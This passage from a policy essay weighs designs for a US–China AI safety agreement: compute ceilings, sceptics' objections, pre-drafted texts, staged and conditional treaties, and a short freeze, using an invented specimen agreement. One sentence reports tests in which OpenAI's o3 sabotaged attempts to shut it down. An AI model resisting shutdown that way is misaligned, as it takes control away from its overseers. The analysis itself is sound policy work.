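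However, MIRI argues for acting early with a strict agreement, and its argument supports the specimen agreement much more weakly. Scher and colleagues would set the ceiling a hundred times lower and restrict research too. They also expect an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement to fail once developers elsewhere catch up, probably within a couple of years. Someone who accepts their account of the danger could reject the specimen agreement on the grounds that it would remove very little risk.

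### Sceptics of a deal with China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any AI treaty with China, so they don't think a better deal is worth waiting for. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese government would let its companies cheat. They also think China favours limits because it is behind and wants to slow the leader down.

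They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled staff, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible, instead of signing a treaty. They cite estimates that Western control over the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years if governments enforce the restrictions properly.

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their worry about unequal compliance. But they acknowledge that their alternative has enforcement problems too. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Their estimate of how long Western control will last also deserves some caution, because they say Claude largely wrote the section it appears in.

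Dodge and Hochberg disagree with MIRI partly about which danger is worse. If the main danger is that China overtakes the United States, a treaty that only American companies obey will increase it. If the main danger is a model that nobody can control, American restraint is still useful when China cheats, because it leaves one fewer place where such a model could appear. Scher argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders along with everyone else, so building it first would be no advantage. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged attempts to shut it down, but they recommend moving as quickly as possible.

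Other sceptics object to particular kinds of deal. R Street supports talks and crisis channels but warns against letting them turn into binding limits. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and leaving out export controls and open-source policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also favours dialogue, but says the United States should reject any deal that trades looser chip controls for Chinese safety promises. At the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy officials who wanted the controls lifted.

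Carnegie's objection would be especially strong in a crisis. China could keep the chips it had received even if the agreement collapsed, while the United States might never be able to tell whether China had kept its promises. The specimen agreement doesn't trade chips for promises, but tired negotiators might add such a trade to get a signature.

Salib accepts that the United States and China are rivals but still wants a deal, and argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States must therefore, on this view, be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both sides. China's refusal would be a problem for any agreement that preserves the current ranking, as the Annex would. Even if American pressure got China to sign, the research on ceasefires gives some reason to doubt that the agreement would last once the pressure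 eased.

### Text drafted before the crisis

Some of these drawbacks arise only because governments would have to choose between a hurried agreement and none. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House want officials to draft agreements in advance, so that a crisis conference can start from a better text. States would first settle the core of the text, including the main obligations, the terms and how to carry them out. They would then add modules for different kinds of crisis, since an attack using an AI-designed pathogen calls for different measures from a failure in the financial system. They would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible.

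In the invented example, suppose a prepared text allowed a good deal to start in the first year and remove 9 points of risk over three years. Negotiators should then try for the good deal if their chance of success was above one in three, even if failure left them with no agreement.

The proposal has a weakness, though. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that officials can draft more easily in calm conditions because they can postpone decisions on enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty. Those are probably the hardest questions, and a crisis conference would still have to answer them in a few weeks.

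Prepared text can also go out of date before anyone uses it, as the 32-bit unit in Miotti's draft already has. The numbers in such drafts are unsettled too. In August 2025 Scher described a draft that required monitoring of any cluster above the equivalent of eight H100 chips, and by November a revision had raised the threshold to 16.

The drafters' assumption about the rate of progress is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues relied on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, but a month later Ho and colleagues published a main estimate of sixfold. To keep the same protection after two years, the parties would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about two chips at the slower rate and to less than one at the faster rate. MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to prevent these gains, but Scher calls verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points.

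The rest of a prepared text would last longer, because rules on who may enter a data centre, how the parties vote and how a member leaves do not depend on the latest training methods. Officials could draft those parts now and leave blanks for the numbers. A small joint group could propose figures every six months, so that a conference would start with recent ones.

Beijing might see a draft written by American officials alone as a trap, and Washington is equally likely to see a Chinese draft that way. Researchers from both countries could work on the first version without committing their governments. Some organisations could also prepare without a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

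### Conditional and staged agreements

The word "conditional" in the conditional AI safety treaty refers to the pause, which governments would have to impose on a model's development if their public AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. The treaty itself would take effect as soon as states ratified it. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, which would avoid much of the trouble with Article 1.

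The institutes would need to judge risk well and trust one another. Each may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on its own country's models, so it would have to accept the others' results for the rest. American and Chinese institutes would each be under pressure to approve their own country's models. Scholefield and colleagues also accept that current tests cannot certify a model as safe.

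A different kind of conditional agreement would take effect only once something triggered it. Wagman's plan to agree in advance on warning signs for slowing development is similar. Governments might accept strict limits more readily if the limits did not apply yet. But a country in the lead would have a reason to deny that the trigger had occurred, which is another argument for signs that outsiders can observe.

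A staged agreement starts with easy commitments and adds harder ones. Scher and colleagues describe one such path, which they call hypothetical rather than a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries then set up secure communication channels, make annual confidential disclosures and give advance notice of major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits and test verification methods before putting the full agreement into effect. The current dialogue and incident channel would fit into the early stages.

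Staging suits governments that don't trust each other, because each step gives them some evidence about whether to take the next. The process can also stall. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related legal form, the framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and add detailed protocols later. Researchers who favour this form for AI recommend listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one.

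Finke would start with restrictions rather than research. The Vienna Convention could begin with research because the ozone layer was thinning slowly, but AI develops too fast for that. A new organisation would then work out the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. The parties would have five years to agree on those conditions, after which they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

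This would give governments some protection while they learned more, but five years is a long time for a fixed limit on compute. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, by the end of that period a developer could do with about 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP what took 10^26 when the agreement was signed. Finke focuses mainly on how to loosen the rules safely, so his plan would need a separate way to tighten them.

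### A short interim freeze

A 90-day freeze would avoid several of these problems. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would improve only about 1.6-fold during the freeze, so a definition would hardly have time to go out of date. The parties would have little need for an amendment rule, and incumbents could not keep an exemption for long. Verification would still be weak, although a government would have less to gain from building a secret data centre during a three-month freeze than a ten-year ban.

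The main danger comes when the agreement ends. Finke notes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend the time preparing to expand. Something similar happened with nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty or inspections. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed, conducting dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. Kennedy concluded that the Soviets had prepared in secret and said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Still, the three countries had gone almost three years without a test, and they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two years after the Soviet series.

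Countries don't always abandon an agreement's limits when it expires. The SALT I Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but the United States and the Soviet Union said they would keep observing its limits while they negotiated SALT II.

The invented example helps show when an expiry date is worth having. Suppose the flawed deal ends after one year unless the parties upgrade it. It removes 2 points in the first year and 6 more if the upgrade succeeds, so the expected total is 2 + 6a, where a is the chance of an upgrade. False assurance in the first year lowers this to 1 + 6a. The table assumes a 20 percent chance of an upgrade.

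| | Deal continues if not upgraded | Deal expires if not upgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Without false assurance | 4 points | 3.2 points |
| With false assurance | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |

Expiry is therefore better when people would keep trusting a deal that had stopped working. Even without this false assurance, expiry could be better if the deadline made governments negotiate harder, but the deadline would have to raise the chance of an upgrade from 20 percent to more than 33 percent.

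The conference could add a sixth article to the specimen agreement, also invented:

> Article 6. This agreement ends twelve months after signature. The parties may renew it only if they also adopt a new limit for Article 1, a definition of covered systems and a procedure for changing both.

A government that preferred no agreement could wait for the limits to expire, and one that wanted better terms could threaten to do so. To weaken that threat, the negotiators could allow one 90-day extension of the limits if talks were still under way, which would give the parties time to finish a text that was nearly ready.
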